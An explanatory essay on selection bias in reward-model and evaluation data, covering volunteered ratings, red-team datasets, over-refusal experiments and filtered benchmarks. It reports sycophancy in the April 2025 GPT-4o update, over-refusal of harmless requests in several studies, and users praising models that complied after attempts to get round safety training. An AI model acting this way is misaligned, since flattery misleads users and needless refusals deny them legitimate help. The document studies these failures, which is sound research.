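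Developers can still recover the order of the answers, however. Ahmadi Fahandar and colleagues prove that if rankings follow the Plackett–Luce model, the answer that most people prefer in any pair also wins most of the selected comparisons, whichever ranking positions developers keep. Two kinds of method therefore recover the true order with enough data. Copeland's method ranks each answer by how many others it beats by majority. The feedback arc set method looks for the ranking that the fewest comparisons contradict.

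Whether Bradley–Terry also recovers the order is an open question. Ahmadi Fahandar and colleagues had no proof, but it did slightly better than the other methods in their simulations with three to seven items, which suggests that it does. They did not show that any method fails. When they replaced Plackett–Luce with the Mallows model of rankings, Bradley–Terry did noticeably worse and Copeland's method did best.

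With other populations, even the order of the answers can be lost. Suppose that, of 100 users, 80 rank the answers A, B, C, ten rank them B, C, A, and ten rank them C, B, A. Ahmadi Fahandar and colleagues show that if developers keep only second and third place, A loses every comparison it appears in, although 80% of users rank it first. The best-worst rule also fails here, recording 80 wins for A over C, ten for B over A and ten for C over A. The rule compares A with B directly only for the ten users who rank B first and A last, so B wins all ten comparisons and a Bradley–Terry model ranks B first.

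These distortions arise because the same judgements determine which pair is kept and which answer wins. If a reward model ranks the answers and a person then compares the top and bottom ones, the choice of pair depends only on the answers, and the person's labels are missing at random (MAR). A correctly specified reward model could learn from these labels without bias, but a misspecified one would fit wide differences in quality and might be poor at choosing between two good answers.

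### Best against worst in practice

In the usual automated pipeline, a reward model both selects the pair and labels it. It scores several answers from the policy, and DPO trains on the highest-scoring answer as chosen and the lowest-scoring one as rejected. Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Finding the Sweet Spot*, tested whether this works better with more answers to choose from. They trained four models based on Llama 3 and Mistral, using 5 to 200 answers per prompt, and measured win rates on AlpacaEval 2. Performance did not improve steadily as the number of answers increased, and it often fell.

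They then fixed the number of answers at 200 per prompt and selected seven: the best, the worst, the one closest to the mean score, and those closest to one and two standard deviations above and below it. This gave 21 possible pairs, and they trained each model on each kind of pair, making 84 policies. In most cases, the best pair combined the answer two standard deviations above the mean with the answer two below. It gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct a length-adjusted win rate of 48.2%, about three points more than the conventional best-worst rule. Pairing the answers one and two standard deviations above the mean gave only 34.6%, so a wide gap does help. None of the 84 policies did worse than the model it started from.

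Best-worst pairs produced the lowest training loss but not the best policy, so Xiao and colleagues suspect that the most extreme pairs lead to overfitting. Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient-Aligned Pair Selection for Personalized Preference Optimization*, argue similarly that when pairs are chosen by likelihood, the least likely answer is often so easy to tell apart from the other that the model learns little from it. For everyday use, Xiao and colleagues recommend pairing the best of all the answers with the worst of a random five. They use the worst of five to approximate the answer two standard deviations below the mean, though with normally distributed scores it would average only about 1.2 below. With this rule, performance did improve as the number of answers grew, up to a point.

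The size of the reward gap may also matter less than other differences between the answers. *DCRM* (Huang and Goyal, 2025) divided each pair's reward gap by a measure of how much the two answers differed in wording and in probability under the starting model. A dataset's average ratio had a correlation of 0.59 with the trained policy's improvement, compared with 0.43 for the reward gap alone. Choosing pairs by this ratio also produced better policies than pairing the best answer with the worst.

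Their experiments included a fixed rule that always prefers the answer from the stronger of two models, regardless of content. Trained on pairs labelled this way, a small Llama 3.2 model's length-adjusted win rate fell from 14.2% to 10.3%. It rose to 20.0% when a reward model labelled the same pairs instead. The stronger model had habits such as using more emojis, and the model trained with the fixed rule picked up its style.

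All these studies measure the quality of the policy, not the accuracy of the learned rewards. When a reward model labels its own best-worst pairs, it always marks the higher-scoring answer as better, however small the gap, so the labels contain no information about how strong a preference is. The three-point gain from less extreme pairs therefore doesn't show whether they bring the rewards closer to human opinion. To estimate the strength of people's preferences from rankings, developers can pick the two positions at random, with every pair equally likely. Ahmadi Fahandar and colleagues note that this adds no bias, because it is equivalent to picking two answers at random.

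## Ratings that users volunteer

Users decide whether to click a feedback button after they have reacted to the answer, whereas developers choose which answers to compare before anyone has reacted to them. The reaction that developers want to measure therefore also affects whether a user gives a rating, so volunteered ratings are likely to be missing not at random (MNAR). Clicking interrupts whatever the user was doing, and a strong reaction is one of the few reasons to do it.

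The same goes for behaviour that products log in the background. People who ask for a new answer mostly disliked the first one, and people who complain in their next message nearly always did. Copying an answer is a sign of approval, but *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (Wang, Yang et al., 2026) points out that users copy an answer only when they are satisfied with it and have a reason to copy it. People often copy a useful factual answer, but they rarely copy part of a casual conversation, even when they enjoyed it.

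Treating answers that nobody copied as bad ones is risky. Suppose users ask how to sort a list in Python, and the chatbot gives some of them a code snippet and others an explanation. The snippet satisfies 60% of its readers, and half of those satisfied readers copy it. The explanation satisfies 80%, but only a tenth of those copy it. The copy rates are 30% and 8%, so a reward model trained on them would score the snippet higher, even though it satisfied a smaller share of its readers.

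### How many people rate, and after what

Users rarely give a thumbs up or thumbs down. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) examines nine weeks of logs from 372 regular users of a coding assistant inside Google. They rated about 200 of 36,000 turns (0.6%), in 2% of conversations. Users of an earlier public chatbot rated messages more often, giving a thumbs up to 2.6% and a thumbs down to 2.2%, but more than two-thirds of users never gave either (*Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, 2023).

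Users' own accounts suggest much higher rates. In *Constraining Participation* (2024), a survey of ChatGPT users, about 29% of those who described how often they give a thumbs up or down said they did so most times or every time they used ChatGPT. Respondents may overestimate how often they click, and people who agree to take a survey about feedback may be unusually willing to give feedback.

A few frequent raters can dominate the data. If 5% of users rate half of the answers they get and everyone else rates 1% of theirs, that 5% supplies 72% of the ratings.

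The channel also affects which reactions reach developers. Nam and colleagues used a language model to classify the tone of each message that followed an answer. About 7% of all messages were negative and 1% were positive, a far more lopsided ratio than in the earlier chatbot's thumbs ratings. These figures are approximate, since the classifier agreed with human judges on 75% of a test sample. The researchers suggest that negative messages are more common because users have to say what was wrong to get a better answer, but gain nothing by praising a good one. Users whose messages were more negative in the first weeks were also slightly less likely to come back. Users who leave stop giving feedback, so later data will over-represent people who were content to stay.

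Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, found a similar imbalance in two public collections of conversations, WildChat and LMSYS. In 109 conversations, they labelled every user message after the first, counting rephrased requests and requests for clarification as negative feedback. By this broad definition, more than half of the later messages contained feedback, and little of it was positive. But the LMSYS conversations came from an earlier study that picked them because they contained feedback, so they can't show how common feedback is in general.

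Praise was an imperfect guide to quality. In both collections, prompts that led to praise were slightly more toxic than random ones. Liu and colleagues read examples and found that users tended to praise the model for going along with inappropriate requests. In LMSYS, many of these users were trying to get around the model's safety training and encouraged it when it complied. A developer who rewards whatever users praise would also reward the model for complying with such requests.

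Training on the feedback gave mixed results. Liu and colleagues first used a method that makes praised answers more likely and criticized ones less likely. On WildBench, a set of difficult user requests, this lowered a Vicuna model's score from 26.0 to 21.3 with LMSYS feedback and to 24.3 with WildChat feedback. A weaker Mistral model barely changed with LMSYS feedback and improved a lot with WildChat feedback.

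The researchers also tested whether complaints identify useful prompts. They had a stronger model write new answers to two sets of prompts, one whose original answers had drawn complaints and one picked at random, and then trained models on each set. On WildBench, training on the random prompts gave better results in all four comparisons, though three of the differences were within the variation between training runs. On the easier MT-Bench, the complaint prompts helped Vicuna but not Mistral.

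Volunteered feedback can still help developers find faults. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) argues that it reveals problems that AI judges often miss. A single complaint can expose a bug, even if the person who made it is an unusual user. Selection bias becomes a problem when developers use the ratings to estimate how good answers are on average.

### What 350 volunteered ratings are worth

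The statistician Xiao-Li Meng worked out how large the error in such an average is. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, proves that

error = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ

The error is the average quality of rated items minus the average quality of all items. Here f is the share of items that get a rating, σ is the standard deviation of quality across all items, and ρ is the correlation between quality and being rated.

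To see why, let S = 1 for a rated item and S = 0 for an unrated one, and let L be its quality. The average quality of rated items is the average of S × L over all items, divided by f. Subtracting the overall average of L leaves the covariance of S and L, divided by f. A covariance is the correlation times the two standard deviations, and the standard deviation of S is √(f(1 − f)). Dividing that by f gives the square root in the formula. Because the derivation uses only algebra, the identity holds for any dataset, however people decided what to rate.

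In the running example, users rated 350 of 5,000 flattering answers, so f is 7% and the square-root term is 3.64. The true share of good answers is 40%, which makes σ 0.49. The correlation is 0.096. Multiplying the correlation, the square-root term and σ gives an error of 0.17, which is the 17-point gap between the 57% in the ratings and the true 40%.

At this rating rate, the correlation could not exceed 0.34 even if only satisfied users rated, so 0.096 is not negligible. If the rated answers were a random sample from 5,000 answers, the correlation would typically be around 0.014.

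Meng also converts the error into an effective sample size, the number of randomly chosen items that would give an equally large error on average. For all but very large samples this is close to

f/(1 − f) × 1/ρ²

which is about 8 here. The 350 volunteered ratings are therefore worth about eight random ones. The 160 ratings of correcting answers, which are 22.5 points too low, are worth about five.

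Collecting more data at the same rate doesn't help, because none of the three factors depends on the number of answers:

| Flattering answers | Ratings | Usual 95% confidence interval | Equivalent random ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 350 | 52.0–62.3% | 8 |
| 50,000 | 3,500 | 55.5–58.8% | 8 |
| 500,000 | 35,000 | 56.6–57.7% | 8 |

As a biased sample grows, its confidence interval narrows around the wrong number. Meng calls this the Big Data Paradox: "the more the data, the surer we fool ourselves." His main example is the 2016 US presidential election, in which Trump voters were slightly less likely to report their preference to a large survey. He estimates the correlation between voting for Trump and reporting a preference at only −0.005. With that correlation, reports from 1% of eligible voters, about 2.3 million people, would have been about as accurate as a random sample of 400.

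Persuading more users to rate may not help either. Suppose a more prominent button leads all users who liked a flattering answer to rate it, and half of those who did not. Now 70% of flattering answers get rated, but satisfied users are still twice as likely to rate, so 57% of the ratings are still positive. The correlation between liking an answer and rating it has risen just enough to cancel the benefit of the higher response rate. The button would reduce the bias only if it brought the two groups' rates proportionally closer together.

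An effective sample size also applies to only one question. The 510 ratings of flattering and correcting answers estimate overall approval as well as about 2,000 random ones would, because the errors for the two types happen to nearly cancel. But the same ratings put the two types in the wrong order.

In practice, developers don't know ρ. Meng explains that they can't calculate it from the ratings alone, because that dataset includes only rated items.

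### Songs that listeners chose to rate

Recommender systems, which predict what people will like from their past ratings, provide the best-measured case of this problem. In August and September 2006, Yahoo studied listeners to its internet radio service, LaunchCast. *Collaborative Filtering and the Missing at Random Assumption* (Marlin, Zemel and colleagues, 2012; first presented in 2007) compares two sets of ratings from the same 5,400 people. One set contains the ratings they volunteered while listening. For the other, each person rated ten songs drawn at random from a list of 1,000.

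*Towards Reliable Recommender Systems for Rating Data* (2024) describes the volunteered ratings as almost bimodal, with one star the most common and five stars next. Among the random songs, each higher rating was less common than the one below it, and four- and five-star ratings were many times rarer than among the volunteered ratings.

The listeners also described their own habits. Here is how many said they rated songs "very often", depending on how they felt about the song:

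| Feeling about the song | Rate such songs "very often" |
|---|---|
| Hate | 78% |
| Don't like | 64% |
| Neutral | 37% |
| Like | 73% |
| Love | 94% |

When the researchers asked directly, 65% said that their opinion of a song affected whether they rated it.

The difference between the datasets came mostly from which songs had ratings, not from people rating the same song differently in the survey. Marlin and colleagues could check this because about 1,700 of the survey ratings were for songs that the same person had already rated on the radio, and the two ratings agreed well.

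Not all of that selection happened at the moment of rating. LaunchCast used listeners' ratings to decide what to play, so they heard more of the music they liked. If the service relied only on recorded ratings, the ratings of songs it did not play could be missing at random (MAR). Marlin and colleagues accept that the two distributions alone don't disprove MAR, but they find the case against it compelling when combined with the listeners' answers. (The participants had volunteered for the study, so the songs were a random sample but the people were not.)

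A follow-up, *Collaborative Prediction and Ranking with Non-Random Missing Data* (2009), tested how this affects predictions. Marlin and Zemel trained several models on volunteered ratings. Some treated the missing ratings as MAR, while two estimated how the chance of a rating depends on its value. They then tested every model on volunteered ratings left out of training and on ratings of randomly chosen songs.

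The models that accounted for selection predicted ratings of randomly chosen songs significantly better than the rest, but a simple model that ignored selection best predicted the ratings users volunteered.

If a chatbot developer tested a reward model on held-out thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the test data would have the same bias as the training data, so the test would favour a reward model that had learned the bias. Marlin and Zemel consider ratings of randomly chosen songs a better test, because a recommender has to predict ratings for songs that the listener has not rated. A reward model likewise has to score answers that nobody chose to rate.

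### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the best-known case of volunteered ratings going wrong in a chatbot. On April 24 and 25, 2025, the company gave ChatGPT users an updated version of GPT-4o, which turned out to be clearly more sycophantic than the one it replaced. Besides flattering people, the new version endorsed their doubts, stoked their anger and encouraged rash decisions.

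The update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and an additional reward signal based on thumbs up and thumbs down from ChatGPT users. OpenAI had reason to expect this signal to help, since a thumbs down usually means that something went wrong. The company now believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also says that user feedback can sometimes favour more agreeable answers, and that this probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy.

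OpenAI's standard evaluations of the model generally looked good, though none of those it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Users also seemed to like the model in A/B tests, which give a new model to a small number of users and compare the results. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the evaluations and A/B tests and released it. By Sunday, April 27, the company had seen enough to change the model's instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version.

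The A/B tests relied partly on the same kind of data as the new reward signal, because OpenAI's usual measures in these tests include thumbs ratings, along with side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. An A/B test can randomize which model people get, but users still choose whether to leave a rating. In the running example, an A/B test between a chatbot that always flatters and one that always corrects would show 57% approval for the first and 37.5% for the second, even though users prefer the second. OpenAI doesn't say which of its measures made the update look good, so we can't tell how much this problem affected the decision.

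### Biased selection or a biased label

OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o case does not establish that the wrong people were rating, because the company did not separate the effect of who chose to rate from the effect of what raters like. Users who enjoyed flattery may have been more inclined to click. But the model might also have learned to flatter if every user had rated every answer. In that case the problem would be the label, because a thumbs up would measure how pleased users were at that moment, not whether the answer was good for them. The ratings also need not have been unusually biased. OpenAI's explanation also involves the balance between reward signals, and even a mild preference for agreeable answers can matter more once the opposing signal is weaker.

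Both faults can occur together, and then their errors add up. In the running example, selection raises the measured approval of flattering answers from 40% to 57%. Suppose the developers care about whether users would still call their answer good a week later, and only 30% would. The ratings are then 27 points too high, with 17 points from selection and 10 from the label.

Getting ratings from everyone in a random sample of users would remove the 17 points due to selection but leave the 10 due to the label. Asking the volunteers again a week later would address the label error but leave the selection error. Meng's identity covers only selection error, and he says explicitly that it assumes the recorded values can be trusted. Yahoo's researchers could separate the two errors because they had ratings of randomly chosen songs and repeated ratings of the same song, but OpenAI reported no comparable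 data.

Later evidence from Anthropic's Claude is ambiguous in the same way. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for conversations that could lead users to believe false things, or to let the AI make moral judgements or important personal decisions for them. Among more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk of this got a higher share of thumbs up than average.

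Approval was above average when there were signs that a user had adopted a false belief, and well below average when users had acted on the AI's advice in ways that did not fit their values, which they often said they regretted. This supports the idea that the label is biased, since people can't mark down a harm they have not noticed. But selection could produce the same pattern if users who felt validated were more likely to leave a rating than users who felt uneasy. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that rated conversations differ from ordinary ones, and that they don't know how the same users would have rated a different answer.

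Selection also makes trends hard to interpret. The share of risky conversations in the rated data rose between late 2024 and late 2025. One explanation the researchers consider is that better models make fewer basic mistakes, so users complain less often. Suppose 30 of 1,000 rated conversations are risky and another 400 are complaints about basic mistakes. If those complaints fall to 100, the risky share rises from 3% to 4.3%, though there are still 30 risky conversations.

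Another possible explanation is that more of the people who give feedback are now vulnerable. This would matter for training if such users are also easier to influence. Suppose 1% of users approve of whatever the chatbot tells them and rate ten times as often as everyone else. They supply about 9% of the ratings. If the reward model cannot distinguish these users by their prompts, their approval raises the reward for flattery for everyone. If it can, the policy would learn to flatter mainly people who write as they do, which would harm them but hardly change average approval across all users. Reweighting the ratings so that these users count as 1% would help in the first case but not in the second, where the labels themselves are unreliable.

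Sharma and colleagues did not train a model on thumbs ratings, but they tested which answers would be encouraged by a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They had Claude Opus 4.5 write 3,600 conversations that invited disempowering answers, for example by ending with a request to be told what to do. They kept the 360 most likely to produce such answers and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer each one 32 times. Choosing the answers that the reward model scored highest did not much change how common disempowering answers were. The reward model therefore did not strongly favour these answers, as users' thumbs ratings seemed to, but using it would not have corrected that preference either.

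## Red-team data

Red-teaming means writing prompts meant to provoke harmful output, so that developers can find a model's weaknesses and fix them through training. Unlike volunteered ratings, which come from users who chose to give them, red-team data comes from people who were assigned to produce it.

Selection affects red-team data in three ways: testers write the prompts, they judge the answers under a separate instruction, and developers often keep only the attempts that worked.

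### What goes missing

Testers trying to provoke harm have no reason to write harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. Suppose users send a chatbot 10,000 messages containing the word "shoot", of which 100 are harmful and the rest are about cameras or basketball. The training set has 500 red-team prompts with this word and 20 ordinary ones. Harmful requests are then 1% of users' "shoot" messages but 96% of those in training.

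In theory, the testers' choice of prompts need not cause bias. They don't choose the labels, so the labels are missing at random (MAR) given the full prompt. A reward model that considered the whole sentence could learn when to prefer a refusal. But there is very little overlap, since only 20 examples would penalize a reward model for relying on the word alone.

Because red-team testers are told to look for harm, nobody judges which answer is more helpful. For example, a user might write something that sounds like a threat against a neighbour. One answer only refuses, and the other explains the legal risks and suggests ways to settle the dispute. A tester comparing them for harm may well call the refusal safer, but an annotator comparing them for helpfulness would pick the other answer. Nobody judges the answers to ordinary prompts for harm, either.

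Keeping only successful attempts discards the information about how often the model fails. If testers try 1,000 times to get medical misinformation and 100 times to get insults, and succeed 20 times at each, the 40 saved conversations make the two problems look equally common, even though the model produced misinformation in 2% of attempts and insults in 20%. The selection ratio is infinite, as it was for solutions that had to pass a test. The 1,060 discarded attempts also contained most of the model's good answers to hostile prompts.

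*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022) rated how successful attacks were, using testers' own reports and a harmlessness score. Developers who keep failed attacks along with such ratings can still calculate a success rate, but only for people who are trying hard to get harmful responses.

### How Anthropic collected its early comparisons

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes two datasets that Anthropic built with crowd workers. The workers chatted with a model that offered two answers at each turn. For the helpfulness data, they asked for help with a task and picked the more helpful and honest answer. For the red-team data, they tried to elicit harmful answers and picked the more harmful one. The core collection had 44,000 helpfulness and 42,000 red-team comparisons. Later rounds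 added 74,000 helpfulness comparisons but only 2,000 from red-teaming.

The team kept unsuccessful attacks as well as successful ones. It dropped comparisons in which the worker had expressed the weakest available preference, which is a mild version of a margin threshold. Selection was stronger among the workers themselves. At one point, about 20 people had supplied about 80% of the data. The team also warned red-teamers about upsetting content and often invited them to switch to the helpfulness task, so those who continued were partly self-selected.

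For a single pair, marking the worse answer gives the same information as marking the better one. The choice mattered here because the conversation continued from the answer the worker picked. Helpfulness conversations tended to improve as they went on, while red-team conversations got worse. According to Bai and colleagues, their models never learned what a sophisticated answer to a harmful request might look like beyond the first turn. The team had workers pick the more harmful answer because it wanted to explore the model's weaknesses fully, and because workers in early trials who had to provoke harm but pick the least harmful answer sometimes got confused and made mistakes.

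Many policies trained earlier in the project gave the same exaggerated answers to anything remotely sensitive, such as recommending therapy to users who expressed any displeasure at all. Bai and colleagues think a reply like "I can't answer that" was probably enough to score very well on red-team prompts. Giving that reply only requires recognizing harmful requests, which is easier than learning to be helpful. The team partly solved the problem by using a larger share of helpfulness prompts in reinforcement learning, and it advised other developers to have workers pick the better answer.

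In the same paper, reward models trained only on helpfulness data did much worse than chance on red-team comparisons, and vice versa. Models trained on a mixture did well on both, especially large ones. The researchers suggest that these models may in effect classify the prompt first and then apply the matching standard.

Classifying the prompts first would not have been hard, because red-team prompts looked different from helpfulness prompts. A detector given no examples of red-team prompts could rate a random one as more unusual than a random helpfulness prompt about 85% of the time, and ten examples raised this to 94%. Classifying first works well as long as every prompt clearly belongs to one set, but a harmless request that looks like an attack would be judged by the wrong standard.

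In a second Anthropic paper, *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) put more of the blame on the judges. They write that the earlier assistant was evasive because crowd workers had rewarded evasive responses to harmful inputs. Their new method still used red-team prompts, but an AI judge replaced the workers who had compared answers for harm. Before that stage, the model also practised criticizing and revising its own harmful answers. The resulting assistant explained its objections instead of dodging the question, so red-team prompts do not make evasiveness inevitable. But the method changed too many other things to show how much of the earlier evasiveness came from the workers' standard.

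### Refusals of harmless requests

Over-refusal means refusing a harmless request, such as how to blow up a balloon. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, come closest to showing that prompt selection can cause it. They took harmful requests from a safety dataset and had GPT-4o remove the harm while changing as little else as possible. One resulting request was how to retrieve documents from an office filing cabinet legally and securely.

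An uncensored version of Llama 3 refused 3.6% of these harmless rewrites. After training only on the harmful originals paired with refusals, it refused all of the rewrites. It still refused 71% when training included harmless general-purpose data with four times the weight of the harmful data. The model refused harmless requests less often the more GPT-4o had reworded them, but it still refused 45% of the most heavily reworded ones.

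The researchers then replaced the general-purpose data, about 22,000 examples, with just 248 harmless examples built from the harmful prompts themselves. Here is what happened on separate benchmarks:

| Harmless data used in safety training | Refuses school maths problems | Refuses harmless requests that look harmful | Answers harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety training | 0% | 17% | 86% |
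| 22,000 general examples | 96% | 99.9% | 1% |
| 248 matched examples | 1% | 59% | 8% |

The matched examples helped far more than a dataset almost 90 times as large, though they made the model slightly less safe. We would expect this if the missing look-alikes were the problem. But the experiment is a crude version of safety training. No commercial chatbot refuses 96% of school maths problems, and the experiment paired prompts with fixed replies and used no human comparisons. Even with the matched data, the model refused harmless look-alikes more than three times as often as it had before safety training.

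Changing only the replies, with the same prompts, also makes a large difference. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, trained models on 1,024 ordinary examples and 256 harmful prompts. In one version, the replies to harmful prompts began with a stock refusal and then explained the danger. In another, they gave only the explanation. Deleting the refusal raised the share of harmless but harmful-looking prompts that a Llama model answered from 39% to 71%. Moving the refusal to the end of the reply raised the share to 60%. On one set of harmful prompts compliance stayed at 2%, and on another it rose from 2% to 6%.

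Kim and Kim conclude that the stock sentence leads models to rely on superficial cues. *Think Before Refusal* (2025) also found that adding explanations to safety training reduced false refusals. In a small check on five prompts, the explanations made a model less sensitive to words like "kill". So a shortage of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones can lead to false refusals, but how often a model makes them also depends on the replies it learned to imitate.

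Nobody outside the companies that make the largest commercial models can trace those models' refusals to training data. Refusal rates vary widely between models. *RefusalBench* (2026) tested models on 12 harmless prompts about biology research, with five trials each, and Claude Opus 4.7 refused in 92% of trials and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 42%. Amazon Nova Pro refused fewer than 1% of prompts overall, including the more sensitive ones, but one alternative framing raised its rate to 87% with no change to its training data.

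Some refusals come from safeguards added to a model rather than from its own training. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 rarely refuses harmless requests on sensitive topics. Claude Fable 5.1 is the same model with additional safeguards, and its cybersecurity classifiers block some harmless uses because Anthropic chose a wide safety margin. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that an earlier model, Claude Fable 5, handed about 8% of the tasks in one outside test to a weaker model. Most of those tasks were science questions.

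People also disagree about what counts as over-refusal. *Blind Refusal* (2026) studies requests for help getting around unjust or absurd rules. Standard tests count a refusal as a mistake only if the request is safe, and these requests do involve breaking rules. Adding harmless look-alikes to the training data would not settle how a model should answer these requests.

### When the rater's objective also shapes the prompt

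In Anthropic's two datasets, a worker's objective determined both what they asked and how they judged the answers. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar treat the prompt and the two answers as the treatment and the label as the outcome. This makes the worker's objective a confounder, the term in causal inference for a variable that influences both the treatment and the outcome.

They give the example of medical experts, who ask about niche topics and like detailed answers full of jargon. A reward model trained on their comparisons would learn that niche medical questions call for jargon. A patient who asks such a question might prefer plain language, but the data contains few patients' judgements of such answers. Assigning prompts to raters at random would remove the confounding, but experts and patients would still disagree, and the reward model would learn an average of their preferences.

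As in the chatbot example, whether the labels are MAR depends on what the developers recorded. Here they need each rater's expertise as well as the prompt and answers, and nothing else may link the questions people ask to their preferences. Overlap must also hold for each group separately:

P(prompt and answers | objective) > 0

for every objective and every combination of prompt and answers that matters. No dataset can contain every possible text, so Kobalczyk and van der Schaar relax this. They require overlap only in the features that affect the reward, such as the topic of the prompt or the accuracy of the answer. This works if those features capture everything about the text that influences people's preferences.

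Anthropic's data doesn't meet even this weaker requirement, because workers never judged red-team prompts for helpfulness or ordinary prompts for harm. The researchers used a version of the data to which an earlier team had added synthetic judgements to fill these gaps. From it, they built training sets of 30,000 comparisons, with the prompt type matching the rater's objective in 50% to 100% of comparisons. At 50%, the objective gives no information about the prompt type, while the 100% set resembles Anthropic's original data.

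They then trained three kinds of reward model on numerical representations of the text from Llama 3:

- The base model takes the rater's objective as one more input alongside the text.
- The multihead model first builds a shared representation of the text, then passes it to one of two separate scoring networks, one for each objective.
- The adversarial model adds a network that tries to guess the objective from the shared representation. The rest of the model learns to make this guess fail, which pushes it to discard whatever gives away the prompt type.

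The test that matters most uses mismatched cases, such as red-team prompts judged for helpfulness. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Prompt type matches objective | Base, mismatched cases | Multihead, mismatched cases | Adversarial, mismatched cases | Adversarial, matched cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 54.9% | 53.8% | 53.5% | 68.4% |
| 90% | 55.9% | 56.3% | 58.9% | 68.4% |
| 80% | 56.7% | 58.6% | 61.3% | 67.9% |
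| 50% | 60.0% | 62.9% | 63.7% | 66.3% |

With a perfect match, all three models score below 55% on mismatched cases. No architecture can make up for the gap, because the network that scores helpfulness never trained on a red-team prompt. But when 10% of the training cases are mismatched, the adversarial model gets more than half of the improvement it gets from full randomization. Adversarial training beats the multihead model by the widest margin, almost three points, when the match is 80% or 90%. It doesn't help at 100%, and it adds less than a point at 50%, where there is no confounding left to remove.

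Like held-out thumbs ratings, held-out comparisons from a perfectly matched dataset would not reveal the problem. The adversarial model scores 68.4% on matched cases, as high as in any of its runs.

These results depend on the experimenters knowing each rater's objective. All three models take it as an input or use it to choose a scoring network, and the adversarial model also needs it for training. This is realistic for red-team data, because developers assign the task and can record it. Ordinary chatbot users don't state their objectives, and Kobalczyk and van der Schaar acknowledge that unobserved confounding is a harder problem and that their experiment does not address it. Their mismatched labels were also synthetic, so the accuracies for those cases measure agreement with generated judgements rather than human ones.

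### Features that rarely come apart

Overlap can also be poor without confounding, when two features of the answers nearly always occur together. This is probably true of refusal and harmlessness in red-team data. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar tested the general problem with UltraFeedback, a dataset that scores answers for truthfulness and instruction-following. They defined the true reward as one quarter truthfulness and three quarters instruction-following, and used it to label pairs of answers. They gave the reward models only the text and the labels.

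The researchers varied how strongly the two features were correlated across 15,000 training pairs. They tested each model on new pairs with the same correlation, and on shifted pairs in which one answer was more truthful and the other followed instructions better:

| Correlation in training | Accuracy on familiar data | Accuracy on shifted data |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69.3% | 64.5% |
| 0.3 | 68.3% | 62.0% |
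| 0.6 | 67.8% | 59.7% |
| 0.9 | 67.6% | 57.8% |

Accuracy on familiar data hardly falls, because a reward model with the wrong weights can still pick the right answer when that answer is better on both features. Only pairs in which the features conflict show which weights are correct. If the differences between answers follow a normal distribution, such pairs make up half of the data at a correlation of 0 but only 14% at 0.9. Shifted pairs are harder even without correlation in training, so the correlation accounts for about seven points (the fall from 64.5% to 57.8%) of the ten-point gap at 0.9.

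A correlation of 0.9, unlike a perfect match between prompt type and objective, leaves some informative pairs in the data, so enough additional data of the same kind could in principle correct the weights. Strong correlations are not unusual, and the two features have a correlation of 0.63 across all of UltraFeedback.

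## Examples an evaluator picks to defeat or to teach a model

Red-team testers write prompts they hope will elicit harmful output. Other evaluators choose an example because a particular model fails on it or because it will help that model learn. The choice is then informative in itself, but naive conditioning leaves out the fact that someone chose the example.

### Keeping the questions a model fails

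Suppose an evaluator writes 1,000 questions, 5% of which have wrong answer keys. A model solves 90% of the 950 correctly keyed questions, so it fails 95. On the 50 questions with wrong keys, its answer matches the key only 1% of the time, so it is marked wrong on about 49.5. If the evaluator keeps only the questions the model was marked wrong on, 34% of them (49.5 of 144.5) have wrong keys.

In terms of the selection ratio, a question with a wrong key is 9.9 times as likely to survive as one with a correct key (99% against 10%). This ratio grows as models improve:

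| Correctly keyed questions the model solves | Wrong keys among the questions it fails |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5% |
| 50% | 9% |
| 90% | 34% |
| 99% | 84% |

With a good enough model, a filter meant to find hard questions mostly finds mistakes in the key.

This filter depends on the label itself, so the labels are missing not at random (MNAR), whereas active learning chooses examples before they are labelled. This matters most where people disagree. Suppose 70% of annotators prefer answer a to answer b, and a reward model correctly predicts that most will prefer a. If developers keep only the labels that contradict the prediction, every remaining label favours b.

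Ordinary annotator mistakes also accumulate among the comparisons a reward model seems to get wrong. If annotators record the wrong choice 10% of the time, and the model independently predicts the true preference 90% of the time, half of its apparent errors are annotators' mistakes.

### Humanity's Last Exam

The best-known dataset built this way is Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of 2,500 difficult questions from the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI. Before a contributor could submit a question, several leading models of the time, including GPT-4o and o1, tried to answer it (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025, *Humanity's Last Exam*). A question with an exact answer qualified only if every model answered it incorrectly, but one model was allowed to get a multiple-choice question right because it could have guessed.

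Contributors made more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions got past the models. If each attempt were a separate question and 5% had wrong answer keys, nearly all of those 3,500 flawed questions would have gotten past the models, making up about 27% of the 13,000. Human reviewers then had to catch them, but the organizers did not expect reviewers to fully verify a solution if that would take more than five minutes.

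Soon after the exam came out, Scale AI offered rewards for reporting significant errors. Later in 2025, FutureHouse, which builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, checked the text-only chemistry and biology questions. It found that published research directly contradicted 29% (±3.7 points) of the answers, and blamed the incentives used to build the exam.

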